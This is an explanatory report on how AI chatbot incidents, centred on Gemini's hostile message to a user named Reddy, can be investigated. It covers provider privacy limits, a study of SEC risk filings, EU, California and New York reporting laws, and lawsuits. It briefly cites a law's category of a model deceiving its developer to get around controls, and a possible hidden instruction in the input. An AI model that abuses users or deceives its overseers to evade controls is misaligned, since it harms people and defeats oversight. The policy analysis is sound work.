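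Privacy rules can also keep a provider's own staff from investigating. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations with Claude, especially those that users have not reported as feedback. The company acknowledges that in 2025 these limits kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to find its bugs. Even after a long investigation, Anthropic could not reproduce the top-k bug on Claude Sonnet 4, and it reversed the change there as a precaution.

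Privacy is a weaker reason for secrecy about Reddy's conversation, because his sister had published the link. Privacy matters more for checking whether the incident was "isolated", since Google would have to search other people's conversations for similar messages. A program could do this and report only the number of matches, so no engineer would have to read a conversation without the user's consent.

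### What companies tell investors

Companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They can be held liable for misleading statements, so they have more reason to be careful in these filings than in a comment to a journalist. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the filings cover harm from AI.

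Researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one incident. They used language models to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, such as toxic content, privacy violations and false information. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had an annual filing in force beforehand and made another annual or quarterly filing afterwards. The researchers checked whether these filings mentioned the incident's type of risk.

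| Type of risk in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Mentioned only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Mentioned only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never mentioned | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%) in their filings. Only 23 incidents (about 1%) led a company to revise its description of a risk in a way that referred to the product, technology or harm involved. Coverage has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type the filings never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

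The Gemini message is one of the study's examples and belongs to the first group in the table. In January 2024, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", along with inaccuracies, discrimination and several other problems. Its next annual filing, in February 2025, repeated the warning and added violations of publicity rights. Allmendinger and colleagues found no change in what Alphabet said about toxic content.

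Alphabet had therefore "covered" the Gemini message without describing it. Like Google's "can sometimes", the warning describes a tendency, and would have been just as true if Gemini had never written to Reddy. This is typical of Alphabet's filings. In a sample of 27 of its covered incidents, one of the models that checked the matches found a passage about the same kind of AI system or use for only five.

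These filings exist to inform investors, so it would be unreasonable to expect them to explain the cause. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may also be too small to matter financially to a company of Alphabet's size. They stress that leaving out a type of risk does not mean a company broke the law. But they note that describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred can mislead investors, and that the SEC has settled cases on this basis.

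The study's databases depend on news coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The study also leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Matching by type is lenient because one vague sentence in a filing can cover many different incidents. A stricter comparison would probably find that the filings cover fewer than half of them.

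Language models did most of the coding, and they can misread an incident or a filing. The researchers compared the main model, Claude Opus 5.5, with a person on 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 for the incidents and 0.89 for the passages, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On other samples, the second coder was Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence because they may make the same mistakes.

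### Whether the law requires a report

Laws in the European Union, California and New York now require AI companies to report some incidents to the authorities. None of these duties applied in November 2024, but they could apply to a similar message in future.

*Article 73* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A general chatbot that helps with homework is probably not high-risk. But the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), notes that providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. The model behind a leading chatbot could well be one of these.

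*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to certain harms. The harm relevant here is "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". The others concern critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, and property or the environment. According to the incident record that Allmendinger and colleagues used, Reddy was scared for more than a day, which was a real harm but very probably not a serious harm to his health. If a reader had attempted suicide after such a message, the provider might well have had to report it, because the definition includes indirect harm.

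California's law, SB 53, has a much higher threshold. In the copy published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- there is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
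- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. An abusive reply that injures nobody falls far short of this threshold. Even a reply that led to one person's death would qualify only if a "loss of control" had caused the death. The law's definitions don't explain "loss of control", and a single reply that breaks the provider's rules seems an unlikely example.

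New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories (amended bill, New York State Senate). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The main difference for reporting is the deadline. Developers have 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

| Law | Would the message to Reddy qualify? | Would one death after such a message qualify? | Must the report give the cause? |
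|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Very probably not | Possibly | Yes, for companies that signed the EU's code of practice |
| California's SB 53 | No | Probably not | Not listed |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Probably not | Not listed |

The last column matters most for learning why a chatbot wrote something. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the most demanding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that signed the code must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. Their first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity, and their final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In California and New York, the reporting form has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and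 whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

Even a detailed report might not reach the public. California and New York exempt these reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems report to the authorities, not the public.

### What a lawsuit or an outside investigation could add

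A lawsuit could overcome some of this secrecy. In a US civil case, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. If someone sued over a message like Reddy's, lawyers could ask for the system prompt, the filter's scores and any internal postmortem. They could also ask what "taken action" meant, whether engineers had rerun the conversation, and whether the company knew of similar messages when it called the incident "isolated". A press office can ignore such questions, as Google did when CBS asked whether a user could have manipulated Gemini.

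Courts can often decide who is responsible for a harm without establishing how a model came to write a sentence. The parties may settle before they exchange documents, or a judge may keep the technical evidence confidential. The public might then learn nothing about the cause.

Independent investigators would be better able to find the cause if they could run the model as well as read the logs. Logs could show that the input contained a hidden instruction or that the filter never ran, but investigators would have to rerun the model with altered prompts to find out whether something like the blank lines in Reddy's last prompt mattered.

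The investigators could protect the provider's secrets by publishing their method and results but not the weights or the full system prompt. They would need to choose the tests themselves and be free to report that they couldn't find the cause. Otherwise, the provider could show them only the records that supported its account.

Outsiders can sometimes check an explanation without special access. If Google had said that two quiz questions in one prompt could make the current version of Gemini hostile, thousands of people could have tried it that week. If they had repeatedly failed to reproduce the hostility, that would have counted against the explanation, although they could have missed a rare effect. Investigating an old incident depends mainly on whether the provider kept the model's weights and the full input.
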